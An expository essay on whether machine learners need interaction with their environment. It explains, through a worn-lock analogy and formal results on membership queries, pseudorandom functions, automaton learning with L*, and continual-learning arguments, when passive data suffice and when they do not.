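# Whether AI systems need an interactive environment to learn: the formal results and the evidence

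## What it means to learn with and without interaction

A machine-learning system learns through interaction when what it does affects what it sees next. It acts, observes the result, and uses that result to choose its next action. A passive learner fits a model to existing data that it had no part in choosing, such as a set of labelled photographs or a large collection of web pages. Theorists have constructed tasks in which a learner that interacts succeeds but a passive learner can only guess. People still disagree about how closely those tasks resemble the ones they want AI systems to do.

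Many researchers once expected interaction to be indispensable. David Chapman, who worked at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s, proposed in 1990 that the field should teach a robot to dance, because dancing is interactive throughout and has no end state to reach. He explained in Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can’t Dance* (2016) that people mostly learn to dance with a more skilled partner, and seldom from a book. DeepMind, the London laboratory behind the Go program AlphaGo, later pursued a similar idea with far more money. Richard Ngo, a research engineer there before 2020, recalled on the podcast Manifold that the company did little language research. He attributed this to its leaders, who "really believed that you needed grounded, embodied data". The company's agents moved around simulated worlds and played games against each other.

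Ngo contrasted this with a paper that, as he remembered it, was by Tomas Mikolov at Facebook and argued that language was enough. If he meant *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, by Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), the two camps were closer than he made them sound, because the paper also proposed learning through interaction, though without a body. Mikolov and colleagues wanted a machine to learn through language, reasoning that people have written down a very large part of what they know. But they refused to treat training data as "a static set of labeled examples". They put their Learner in something like a text adventure game, where a scripted Teacher set tasks and gave rewards, and a scripted Environment responded to typed commands.

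In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns without interaction, by predicting text that other people wrote. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues judged in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that the vast majority of such a model's learning took place in this stage, and they pointed to the abilities that came out of it, such as using software tools. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, used to think that a system must act in the world to grasp everyday physics, but he says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* that "passive observation" now seems to be enough. Achille and Soatto, however, argue in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) that a system must control how it acquires its data if it is to understand physical objects, more so for sight than for sound.

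### Four ways to learn a lock

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) treats interaction as a matter of degree, with learning problems ranging from those where the dataset is fixed in advance to those where the learner's decisions shape all later data. A lock can illustrate the main positions in this range.

Suppose a door has a four-digit keypad, which allows 10,000 codes, and the lock is worn. It clicks once for each correct digit from the left, stopping at the first wrong one. If the code is 4093, someone who enters 4071 hears two clicks.

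A passive learner reads a log of codes that other people entered at random, with the clicks noted beside each one. A hundred entries will almost certainly reveal the first digit. There is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them has the first two digits right, and about a one per cent chance that one has the whole code right. The learner needs about 10,000 entries for a 63 per cent chance of seeing the whole code.

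Now suppose the learner can choose the codes but must submit the full list before it hears any clicks. Each code is a query, a question that the learner picks and the environment answers. The whole list is one round, a batch of queries fixed before the learner sees any of the answers. Choosing the codes helps the learner avoid repeats but does little else. To be certain of identifying the code, the learner needs a list of 9,000 entries. For each of the 1,000 possible combinations of the first three digits, it has to try nine of the ten possible last digits, because a code that starts with any other combination gives no information about that last digit.

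A learner that can adapt its queries to earlier answers needs at most forty. It finds the first digit in at most ten tries, then holds that digit in place while it finds the second in at most ten more, and so on for all four digits. The drop from 9,000 to forty is a simple example of what theorists call a separation, a proof that one way of learning succeeds on a task where another fails or needs far more data or time.

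The gain depends on the clicks. If the lock is silent and only opens or stays shut, each failed guess rules out one code, so the learner could have written the same list of guesses in advance. Adapting to answers helps only when an answer makes some later question more useful than it was before.

When a learner interacts with an environment, its actions change the environment's state, and the state determines what it can find out next. A query doesn't change the state. Suppose that a wrong digit shuts off the lock's keypad until morning, and that behind the door is a second door with its own code. A learner that can query anything could ask about the inner door immediately, but one that has to act in the environment must open the outer door first, and each wrong digit makes it wait until morning to try again.

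*Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) makes a related distinction between passive and active cases. In the passive case, the task is to predict a sequence that the predictions cannot affect, such as the movement of the planets across the sky. In the active case, such as chess, a player's moves help determine what the player sees next. An astronomer who chooses where to point the telescope falls between the two, because the choice affects which data arrive but not how the planets move.

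Reinforcement learning studies learners that choose actions to maximise a reward, usually in the resident's setting. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the learner has observed so far, such as "press the lowest digit not yet ruled out". An episode is one run of the task from start to end, here one evening's attempt to get inside. The horizon is the number of steps in an episode, which for two doors with four-digit codes is eight key presses. Long horizons make blind trial and error very slow. Foster and Rakhlin describe a chain of steps, each with one good action and one bad one, in which a bad action ends the episode and the only reward comes after the last step. A learner that chooses at random completes a chain of twenty steps about once in a million episodes.

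### Gathering data, training and performing

The claim that a task "needs interaction" can mean that somebody must interact to produce the data, that the learner itself must interact during training, or that the finished system must interact to do its job. One of these can be true without the others. Someone had to test the worn lock to produce the log, but a learner can study the log without touching the keypad, and once the code is known, opening the door takes no further testing. A locksmith may learn the trick with the clicks entirely from a manual, but she still has to try codes when she is called to an unfamiliar door.

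Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to experiment by imitating an expert, without acting during training. In each episode, the agent had to push one of five variables as high as possible. Some variables influenced others, and the pattern of influence changed between episodes. The training data were records of an expert that first intervened on every variable in turn, setting its value instead of only observing it, and then used what it had found to reach the goal. The agent learned to predict the expert's actions. At test time it ran its own experiments and earned close to the best possible reward, even where success depended on a causal link that no training record contained. In follow-up tests, an agent that could only observe at test time failed at the task, so the agent needed to interact at test time even though it had not needed to during training. The conditions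 were favorable, because the expert was close to optimal and there were enough records that the agent never had to train on the same episode twice.

A language model trained on text is in much the same position. A great deal of writing records what happened when people acted on the world. In a thread on a repair forum, one person describes a fault, another suggests a fix, the owner reports that it failed, and a third suggestion works. A model trained on the thread gets the results of an experiment it did not run. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby compared learning from data to reading every book in the Library of Congress, and called the result second-hand knowledge. The comparison is fair as long as one remembers that somebody gained that knowledge first-hand, so the model is learning passively from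 data that interaction produced.

A system that learns only from a record cannot try other actions to see what would happen. Foster and Rakhlin give the example of a doctor who sees how patients fare under the treatments they received, but never how they would have fared under others. Anyone who later studies the doctor's files lacks the same information. Coverage is the extent to which a dataset, or a model's own attempts, include the situations and actions that a good policy needs. A log kept by a family that always comes in through the garage covers the garage keypad thoroughly but has no data on the front door, and more years of the same log would not add any.

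The table sets out how some familiar cases divide.

| Case | Interaction in gathering the data | Interaction in training | Interaction in performing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the positions of planets | None needed | None | None |
| Sorting images, after asking people to label chosen ones | Yes, by the learner | Yes | None |
| Pretraining a language model that will hold conversations | Yes, by the people who wrote the text | None | Yes |
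| The agents of Lampinen and colleagues | Yes, by the expert | None | Yes |
| A robot that learns to walk by trying | Yes, by the learner | Yes | Yes |

The training methods are named according to the middle column. Online reinforcement learning maximises reward through actions the learner takes while it learns. Offline reinforcement learning also aims to maximise reward, but it works from a fixed record of past actions and their results. Imitation learning usually starts from a fixed record too, but it learns to predict what a demonstrator does, whether or not the record includes rewards. In what is usually called active learning, the learner chooses which data to collect, such as which images to have labelled, and earns no reward along the way.

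### What it means to fail

The baseline for any learner is chance, the score it would get by ignoring all data. Chance is one half on a fair yes-or-no question and one in 10,000 for a single try at the keypad. Garrido (2025) tested whether V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting parts of videos, made larger prediction errors on physically impossible clips than on possible ones. Copies with random, untrained settings scored near chance, and the trained network scored above it. The network had therefore learned something from passive video, though a score above chance may still be far from mastery.

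A claim that some kind of learner cannot beat chance always concerns a family of environments. For any single lock there is a program that prints the right code without looking at anything, so it would make no sense to call that one lock unlearnable. Foster and Rakhlin make the standard explicit. Let $M$ range over the environments that the learner might face, and let $\mathrm{Perf}_T(A, M)$ be the error of algorithm $A$ in environment $M$ after $T$ data points or rounds of interaction. The difficulty of the problem is then

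$$\min_{A}\ \max_{M}\ \mathrm{Perf}_T(A, M),$$

the error of the best algorithm in the environment that suits it worst. The expression puts no limit on the algorithm's computing time. When the error stays high even so, the learner faces a statistical barrier: the data do not settle the answer, or too few can be had. Achille and Soatto have a homely example of data that do not settle the answer. A finite set of photographs that someone has labelled "kitchen" may fit "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff" just as well, and no amount of thought about those photographs will decide between them. The hundred-entry log of the worn lock is a case of too few data, since a longer one would have done.

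With a computational barrier, by contrast, the data contain the answer, but no feasible computation extracts it. By convention, "feasible" means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^3$. For an input of size 100, $n^3$ is a million steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly, while an exhaustive search through $2^n$ possibilities would take about $10^{30}$ steps. The convention is crude (a running time of $n^{50}$ is polynomial but impractical), but it gives theorists a clear dividing line.

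Computational barriers in learning mostly come from cryptography, which supplies problems designed to be hard. Its basic object is the one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes, since computers can multiply them quickly but there is no known fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Formally, "infeasible" means that any polynomial-time algorithm given the output for a random input of length $n$ finds a matching input with a probability that shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. No one has proved that one-way functions exist.

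A pseudorandom function has a short secret key, and no feasible computation without the key can distinguish its outputs from random bits. Suppose the owner of a very large estate of flats uses such a function, with a 128-bit key, to turn each flat's number into its door code. A learner with realistic computing power who studies the codes of a thousand flats will predict the next code no better than chance, or only negligibly better. Yet those thousand codes very probably determine the key, because hardly any of the other $2^{128}$ possible keys would reproduce them all. A learner with unlimited computing power could therefore try every key and work out the code for every flat.

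Asking about the next flat itself would help this learner. Choosing which thousand other flats to ask about would not, even if it picked each one after hearing the last answer, because a pseudorandom function's outputs must by definition look random even to an observer who chooses the inputs this way. Whether interaction gets a learner past a computational barrier therefore depends on which questions it can get answered.

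## Environments where examples alone leave a learner at chance

Theorists build a task where choosing the inputs helps by modifying a pseudorandom function so that its outputs on certain inputs reveal the key. Random data will almost never include those inputs.

The questions are membership queries, in which the learner chooses any input and the environment returns its label. Bary (2015), in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*, compares them to a small child asking "What is that?", while ordinary examples are like a parent pointing at a cat and naming it. Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of learning allowed both. Today the model's name, "probably approximately correct" or PAC, usually refers to learning from examples alone, where labelled inputs are drawn at random from some distribution. The learner must use a feasible amount of data and computation to produce a rule that, with high probability,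 makes few errors on further inputs from the same distribution.

### A key that neighbouring inputs give away

In *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012), Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade studied learners that may ask only about inputs close to an example they have received. In an appendix, they built a class of functions for which asking about inputs that differ from an example by a single bit is enough to help the learner.

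Let $f_s$ be a pseudorandom function with an $n$-bit key $s$, which turns each $n$-bit string into one bit. Put the $2^n$ strings in numerical order and cut them into $n$ equal blocks $A_1, \dots, A_n$, one for each bit of the key. The blocks are public and only the key is secret. An input to the task consists of a switch bit followed by an $n$-bit string $x$, and its label is

$$g_s(0x) = f_s(x), \qquad g_s(1x) = f_s(x) \oplus s_i \quad \text{for } x \in A_i,$$

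where $\oplus$ gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. With the switch off, the label is the pseudorandom bit. With the switch on, it is the same bit, flipped if the key bit for that block is 1.

With the four-bit key 1011, each block holds four strings. Counting from zero, the string 0110 is number six, so it is in the second block. The second key bit is 0, so the inputs 00110 and 10110 have the same label. The string 1100 is number twelve, in the fourth block, where the key bit is 1, so 01100 and 11100 have opposite labels. Either label alone looks like a coin flip, but comparing the two labels in a pair gives one bit of the key.

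A learner with queries therefore takes a random example, flips the switch bit and asks for the label of the result. The pseudorandom bit cancels, because $g_s(0x) \oplus g_s(1x) = s_i$. Each such pair yields one key bit at random, which may be one the learner already has. When it has $k$ of the $n$ bits, the next pair is new with probability $(n-k)/n$, so the expected number of pairs is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{n}{n-k} = n\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

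For a 128-bit key this comes to about 695 pairs. The first half of the key takes about 88 pairs, while the last missing bit takes 128 on average. A learner can skip the query whenever an example falls in a block it has already dealt with, so it needs only 128 queries, though it still needs about 695 examples. It could also stop after about 235 pairs, when about twenty bits are missing, and test the million possible completions against labels it has already seen.

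Once the learner has the key, it can compute every label itself, so it needs no more interaction. The learner could also collect all its examples first and submit their neighbours in a single round, so it doesn't need to adapt its questions.

A passive learner with a billion random examples can read off a key bit only if they include both $0x$ and $1x$ for the same $x$. With 128-bit strings, the chance of even one such pair is below one in $10^{20}$, so the learner almost certainly has no two labels it could usefully compare. If $f_s$ were a truly random function, every label would be an independent coin flip, and no method could beat chance on a new input. A feasible learner that scored 60 per cent on labels from a pseudorandom function could be used to distinguish that function from a truly random one. Anyone could train it on the outputs of an unknown function and test it on new inputs,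 and a score well above one half would show that the function was not truly random. No such learner exists, because a pseudorandom function is defined as one that no feasible test can distinguish from a truly random function.

The proof that the passive learner fails assumes that one-way functions exist, but the learner with queries succeeds whether or not they do. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 how to build pseudorandom functions from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that no feasible computation can distinguish from true randomness. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later proved that any one-way function can be used to build such a generator.

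The proof also has a gap that Awasthi and colleagues don't address. Bits of the key that drives $f_s$ also flip the labels. The definition of a pseudorandom function covers an observer who sees the function's outputs, but this learner sees outputs mixed with bits of the key, and someone building the detector would need those bits to prepare the training data. It would be surprising if the mixing helped a passive learner against a well-designed function, but the definition alone doesn't rule it out.

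Another construction in the same appendix avoids the problem. The labels are the plain outputs of $f_s$, except on the $n$ inputs that contain a single 1. If that 1 is in position $i$, the label is $s_i$, bit $i$ of the key. With 128-bit inputs, a random example is one of these with probability $2^{-121}$, so a passive learner sees ordinary pseudorandom bits and stays at chance. A learner that can query any input can get the whole key by querying the 128 special ones. Small changes to random examples are useless, because a typical example has about 64 ones and nearly all of them would have to be changed to 0. This separation between passive learning and learning with queries assumes only that one-way functions exist.

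The learner doesn't have to ask the questions itself in either case. Awasthi and colleagues point out that their first class is also learnable from a random walk, a sequence in which each input differs from the previous one in a single random bit. The walk flips the switch bit roughly once in 129 steps, and a learner that only watches then learns a key bit. A log of somebody else's queries would also work. The passive learner lacks the right pairs of inputs, so these constructions show how someone must gather the data, not that the learner must act during training.

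### Parities, automata and other natural tasks

Bary calls the switch-bit class "highly artificial", which is fair, since Awasthi and colleagues designed it to separate the two kinds of learner. But some tasks not designed for that purpose behave similarly.

Parity with noise is one such problem. The label records whether an odd number of 1s fall within a hidden subset of the input's bits. If all the labels are correct, a passive learner can find the subset with linear algebra. If one label in ten is wrong, this method fails, and no feasible method is known for the general problem. Awasthi and colleagues observe that queries make the problem easy. The learner flips one bit of an example and checks whether the label changes. If both labels are correct, a change means that the bit belongs to the subset. With one label in ten wrong, 82 per cent of these comparisons still give the right answer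 (both labels are correct, or both are wrong), so a majority vote over a few dozen examples will usually settle each bit.

Functions that depend on only $k$ of their $n$ input bits show a similar gap. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) reports that, when inputs are uniformly random, a learner with queries needs time that grows like $2^k$ times a polynomial in $n$. From random examples alone, the time grows like $n^k$ if noisy parities on a few bits are as hard to learn as people believe. Ignoring constants, $2^k$ is about a thousand and $n^k$ is $10^{30}$ when $n = 1000$ and $k = 10$.

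The best-known natural case is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. Each symbol determines the machine's next state, and the machine accepts the string if it finishes in one of certain states. In 1987, Dana Angluin published an algorithm for learning automata, usually called L*. Besides making membership queries, her learner can propose a complete automaton. A teacher then confirms the proposal or supplies a counterexample, a string that the proposed automaton gets wrong.

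A sealed box has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and a lamp. The lamp is on when the number of *a* presses is a multiple of three, including zero. Pressing *b* does nothing. The learner doesn't know this, but it can reset the box, press any sequence and look at the lamp. In the version of L* taught at the University of Oxford (2017), which includes refinements by Rivest and Schapire, the learner keeps a list of access words, which are sequences that lead to the different states it has found, and a list of test words, which are endings that distinguish those states.

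Both lists start with only the empty sequence. Pressing *a* turns the lamp off, so *a* must lead to a new state, and the learner adds *a* to the access words. After *b* the lamp is still on, and after *aa* or *ab* it is off, so these look like states the learner already has. The learner proposes a machine with two states, in which the first *a* turns the lamp off for good. The teacher replies with the counterexample *aaa*, which turns the lamp on.

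In the proposed machine, *a* and *aa* lead to the same state, but one more *a* turns the lamp on after *aa* and leaves it off after *a*. The learner therefore adds *a* to its test words and *aa* to its access words, and fills in a table.

| Access word | Lamp now | Lamp after one more *a* |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | On | Off |
| *a* | Off | Off |
| *aa* | Off | On |

The learner then tries each access word with one more button press. The sequence *aaa* gives the same row as the empty sequence, and adding *b* never changes a row, so there are no new states to find. The learner proposes a machine with three states, and the teacher confirms it. In all, the learner has seen the lamp's response to eleven sequences, including the counterexample.

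Every counterexample reveals at least one more state, so the learner can make at most as many wrong proposals as the machine has states. The total number of questions is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Unlike the learner that collects key bits, this one works over many rounds, because it can't know which endings to test until a proposal has failed.

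Random examples can largely replace a teacher who can check a whole automaton, which is useful because such a teacher seems unrealistic. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compares the two. If a proposed automaton is wrong on more than one input in a hundred, it has less than a one per cent chance of passing 460 random examples. Random examples and membership queries together are therefore enough to learn automata in the PAC sense.

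Random examples without queries are probably not enough to learn automata efficiently. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved that an efficient passive learner for automata would break well-known public-key cryptosystems. In these systems anyone can encrypt, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt. A codebreaker can therefore produce any number of labelled examples by encrypting known bits and recording each ciphertext with its bit. If a modest-sized automaton can decrypt suitably formatted ciphertexts, a learner that succeeds on automata can learn to decrypt them, whatever form its rule takes. A membership query would amount to having the key-holder decrypt a message of the codebreaker's choice, which the public key doesn't make possible.

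*On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (Attias, Reyzin and colleagues, 2025) lists later proofs that reach the same conclusion from three other assumptions. One of those assumptions implies that learning is hard even when the inputs are uniformly random strings. The case for the gap therefore doesn't depend on a single cryptosystem.

These separations all rest on unproved assumptions. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a much smaller one that needs no such assumption. Suppose one input turns up 97 per cent of the time, a thousand rare inputs share the other 3 per cent, and the label of each rare input is independent of all the others. To be sure of an error below 1 per cent, the learner has to know about two-thirds of the rare labels. With queries, it asks for 667 of them. With random examples, it has to wait for the rare inputs to come up, and it needs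 about 37,000 examples on average. The obstacle is statistical, so more computing power would not help, but the passive learner can still reach the same error with about 55 times as much data.

### When queries do not help

A query teaches the learner nothing if the learner could have predicted the answer, or generated it, without asking. Most of the negative results rely on putting the learner in that position.

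A DNF formula is an OR of ANDs, such as "fever and cough, or rash and no vaccination". Angluin and Kharitonov proved in 1995 that if DNF formulas can be learned efficiently with queries under every distribution of inputs, they can also be learned efficiently from random examples alone. The proof assumes one-way functions that resist a somewhat stronger attacker than usual, one with a separate circuit for each input length. Roughly, every input that the distribution can produce carries a digital signature that the learner can't forge, and the formula assigns the label 1 to any input with an invalid signature. The learner can therefore predict that any new input it makes up will be labeled 1, so querying it doesn't help.

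The results depend heavily on the input distribution. When inputs are uniformly random, forgeries and genuine inputs are no longer separate, and Jeffrey Jackson's algorithm from the 1990s learns DNF formulas efficiently with queries. The best known methods without queries take more than polynomial time, though far less than exponential time. Nobody has proved that an efficient method without queries is impossible.

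Attias and colleagues used the result on DNF formulas to settle part of a question about regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. Regular expressions describe the same sets of strings as finite automata, so L* can learn these sets, but it takes time polynomial in the number of states, which may be exponential in the length of the expression. For example, a short expression can describe all strings over a two-letter alphabet whose twentieth symbol from the end is an *a*, but a deterministic automaton for that rule needs $2^{20}$ states, about a million, because it must keep track of the last twenty symbols.

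A DNF formula, however, converts easily into a short regular expression. Over four bits, the condition "first bit 1 and third bit 0" becomes the pattern "1, anything, 0, anything", and an OR of conditions becomes a choice between patterns. An efficient learner for regular expressions would therefore also learn DNF formulas efficiently. The table shows what Attias and colleagues report. "Hard" always means hard under some cryptographic or similar assumption. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states.

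| How the rule is written | Random examples only | With queries, any distribution | With queries, uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic automaton | Hard | Feasible | Feasible |
| Nondeterministic automaton | Hard | Hard | Open |
| Regular expression | Hard | Hard | Open |
| Regular expression that also allows "and" or "not" | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The top row is the only one where queries are known to let the learner succeed, even though all four rows describe the same sets of strings. Whether interaction helps depends on which rules count as simple, and so on what kind of world the learner can expect.

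The results so far assume that some rule in the class fits the data exactly. In agnostic learning there may be no such rule, and the learner must do almost as well as the best rule in the class. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that queries don't change what can be learned efficiently in this setting if the learner must handle every distribution. Because no rule has to hold beyond the data, the label of an input the learner makes up may be unrelated to the labels it is scored on. He also found a class for which queries do help when inputs are uniformly random, assuming one-way functions exist.

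Awasthi and colleagues proved that, even with uniform inputs, queries that change at most a fixed number of an example's bits can be useless for agnostic learning. They add check digits to each input, like those in a credit card number, so that changing a few bits of a valid input always makes it invalid. Invalid inputs are labelled by coin flips. A learner that queries inputs near an example therefore gets random labels, except possibly for one valid input whose label it could have learned from an ordinary random example.

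Lange and Qiao studied the case between the two extremes, where the learner may assume a particular distribution but has to notice if the assumption is false. In this setting, called testable learning, the learner either returns a rule close to the best available or rejects the data as not fitting the assumption. It must not reject data that do fit. They proved that queries can't make such a learner more than polynomially faster than an ordinary agnostic learner that relies on the same assumption and sees only random examples.

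Their proof turns a testable learner that needs queries into a way to solve a problem that provides only labeled examples. The problem is to decide whether the labels on uniformly random inputs follow some rule in the class or are purely random. In the simplest version of the proof, one picks a random function $f$, discards every example whose label disagrees with $f$, and runs the learner on the rest, using $f$ to answer its queries.

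If the labels are coin flips, the filter removes half the examples at random. The remaining inputs are still uniform, so the learner must accept them and return a rule. That rule does no better than chance on held-out examples, because the labels come from a random function. If the labels follow a real rule, the filter may distort the distribution, and the learner may reject. If it doesn't reject, it must return a rule with low error. Both outcomes differ from the coin-flip case, so the learner's behaviour shows which case holds, and an earlier result turns any method for telling these cases apart into a method for learning from random examples. Coin flips could have replaced the learner's queries. Testable learning from examples alone can be much harder than ordinary agnostic learning, and Lange and Qiao leave open whether adding queries could speed it up.

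In practice, someone must also be able to answer the learner's questions. L* builds its questions by joining fragments, and the results may look like nothing in the data. Eric Baum and Kevin Lang encountered this problem in 1992, when they tried a query algorithm on handwritten digits. As Bary recounts, a person scanned through computer-made images between, say, a 5 and a 7, and clicked on the one at the edge of recognisability. The resulting classifier did worse than three standard methods that used extra random examples, and even worse than drawing the boundary halfway between the two starting images. Many researchers concluded that membership queries were useless in practice. Bary objects that the question was a strange one to put to a person, and that the algorithm made no use of extra random examples.

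Researchers restricted queries to small changes to deal with this problem, since a doctor can probably make sense of a real patient's record with one entry altered. But *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) proves that, if the learner must handle any distribution, queries that change up to $n^{0.99}$ of an input's $n$ bits don't help with automata, so the advantage of L* depends on its freedom to ask about strange strings. Single-bit changes do help with DNF formulas when the data include clear-cut cases, in which exactly one of the formula's conditions holds and no single change would make a different one hold instead. The learner flips each bit of such a case in turn, and the flips that change the label show which bits the condition mentions. Without queries, this task is at least as hard as learning decision trees, which researchers also believe to be infeasible from examples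 alone. In an experiment on the sentiment of tweets, Bary collected roughly this kind of information from ordinary annotators, along with labels, and got better results from fewer examples.

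## Environments where interaction has to continue

In the constructions so far, the learner can stop querying once it has the key or the automaton. Interaction has to continue only if something that matters to the task keeps changing, past observations don't predict the changes, and the agent has to look to see them.

### A secret that keeps changing

An invented example with a single hidden bit shows this. At each step, with probability $p$, the environment replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin flip, and the agent guesses the current value. The agent may also probe, which reveals the current bit. It sees its total score only at the end, because immediate feedback on a guess would reveal the bit without a probe.

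Suppose the agent last probed $t$ steps ago. With probability $(1-p)^t$ the environment hasn't redrawn the bit since, and the agent is right. Otherwise the bit is a fresh coin flip, and the agent is right half the time. Its chance of being right is therefore

$$(1-p)^t + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-(1-p)^t\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^t.$$

For $p = 0.1$, this probability is about 0.67 after ten steps and 0.503 after fifty. Summing the excess over one half shows that a probe yields at most five correct guesses beyond chance, however long the agent relies on it. An agent that probes a thousand times in a million steps therefore scores at most 50.5 per cent, and the score of any agent that permanently stops probing approaches chance in the long run. This limit is statistical and requires no cryptographic assumption, because the new coin flips are independent of the old ones.

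Somebody therefore has to keep probing, but it need not be the agent, because a live feed of another agent's probes is as useful as probing, though an old log is useless. To prevent the agent from learning from the feed, the environment can encrypt each reply under a public key that the prober sends with its request, so that only the prober can decrypt it. The encryption has to use fresh randomness, or a reader could encrypt a 0 and a 1 under the same key and see which one matched the reply. The feed also has to leave out the guesses, because a guess made just after a probe reveals the bit. An agent with feasible computing power that only reads the feed then does at most negligibly better than chance. This part relies on a cryptographic assumption, because an agent with unlimited computing power could break the encryption.

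### Continued interaction without continued training

An agent can succeed in this environment with a very short policy of probing at every step and reporting the result. In the encrypted version, it must also generate keys and decrypt replies, both standard routines. The policy never changes and needs no training, so the agent has to interact forever to perform the task but not to learn it. If probes are scarce, an agent with a little memory can probe every fifth step and repeat the last answer in between, which is right about 91 per cent of the time. A passive learner could even learn the policy from an expert's own records, much as the agents of Lampinen and colleagues learned to run experiments.

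The agent that probes every fifth step has converged under both definitions in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023), although storing each new answer could be considered learning. Under the first definition, an agent has converged when the smallest number of internal states that can describe its future behaviour can no longer fall. This agent needs nine states, one for when a probe is due and two for each of the four steps in between, and it will always need the same nine even though its memory keeps changing. Under the second, an agent has converged when its performance changes only if its internal state does. This agent's chance of being right depends only on how long ago it probed, which its memory tracks.

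The fixed policy's task is easy because the unknown is one bit and the way to find it out never changes. If the environment could also change where to look or what the replies meant, the policy would need rules for working that out too. The more the environment could change, the closer such a policy would come to a learning algorithm, which is itself a fixed program that updates stored numbers. In practice, the question is how much has to change inside the agent and whether its memory can hold it.

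### An agent smaller than its world

Some researchers think that too much will change for a fixed policy to cope. Javed and Sutton's (2024) big world hypothesis holds that the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) conclude that the world will therefore always seem to be changing from the agent's perspective, so the agent has to keep interacting with it and updating what it knows.

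An agent may have to keep interacting even if its environment does not change. Suppose a courier can remember a hundred streets and works in a city with ten thousand, covering one district a month. She does best by learning each month's streets and forgetting the previous month's. If she stopped learning after January, she would not know the streets she needed in February.

Limited computing power, like limited memory, can force an agent to keep interacting. Suppose the environment with the hidden bit redraws it using a pseudorandom generator with a short seed instead of real coin flips. The seed determines every future value of the bit. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the seed from enough probes and never probe again, but an agent limited to feasible computation would have to keep probing. Whether interaction has to continue can therefore depend on the agent as much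 as on the environment.

Rafiee and Sutton give an argument rather than a proof, and they somewhat hastily infer what the agent needs from the size of the world. A task can be small even in an enormous world. For example, a thermostat interacts with its surroundings for as long as it runs and could store only a tiny fraction of the information in them, yet it never has to learn anything.

Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that researchers who want to study agents that never finish learning need an artificial environment that requires continual learning. In such an environment, every agent should be limited by its capacity, and any agent that stops learning should do worse than it could have. Researchers usually arrange this by setting a limit on the agent by hand, such as a cap on how much information it may store. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues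 (2025) object in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that such limits can be arbitrary, are hard to measure and enforce, and may remove the benefit of building a larger agent.

They make the agent a part of its environment instead. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which every cell follows the same rule, based on its eight neighbours. Given enough room, the grid can run any program. An agent here is a finite patch of cells that runs a program, receives inputs at its edge, and is always smaller than the grid around it.

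#### What "interactivity" measures

Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a quantity for such an agent to maximise, which they call interactivity. Let $b_t$ be the agent's input and output at step $t$. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, and $K(x \mid y)$ the length of the shortest one that prints $x$ when given $y$. The interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_t \dots b_{t+T-1}) - K(b_t \dots b_{t+T-1} \mid b_0 \dots b_{t-1}),$$

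or how much shorter a description of the agent's future becomes for someone who has a record of its past. An agent that always does the same thing scores near zero, because its future is short to describe anyway. An agent that acts on coin flips also scores near zero, because the record doesn't help. A high score takes behaviour that is complex on its own and predictable from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues hold that this measures a capability for continual adaptation, a thesis they describe as speculative and philosophical.

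Their first theorem says that the highest interactivity an agent can reach is between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, give or take a constant. The upper limit looks doubtful as they state it. The proof assumes that the agent generates its own behaviour, but $b_t$ includes the inputs, which come from outside. If the environment keeps repeating the same million random bits, even a tiny agent that ignores them has an interactivity of about a million. The limit makes sense for an agent that produces everything it observes, but even such an agent can have high interactivity without adapting to anything. For example, a loop of tape with a thousand recorded coin flips has an interactivity of about a thousand, close to the maximum for an agent with a thousand bits of memory.

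Lewandowski and colleagues' claim that an agent must never stop learning comes from a second theorem, which uses an approximate version of the measure. No program can compute $K$ in general, so they replace it with prediction error. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour. They add up the predictor's squared errors over the next $T$ steps twice, once with the predictor frozen as it is now and once with it learning along the way. The score is the frozen total minus the learning total. By the theorem, an agent maximising this score is limited by its finite capacity, and if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

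If the predictor stops learning, the two totals are equal and the score is zero, so that part of the theorem holds by construction. If the policy stops changing, then according to the proof the predictor could eventually master the resulting behaviour and have nothing left to learn, but the proof doesn't establish that this always happens. In the proof for agents described as automata, "stops learning" means that the whole internal state freezes, so the agent can't remember even its last observation. By that standard the policy that probes every fifth step is still learning, so its success doesn't conflict with the theorem.

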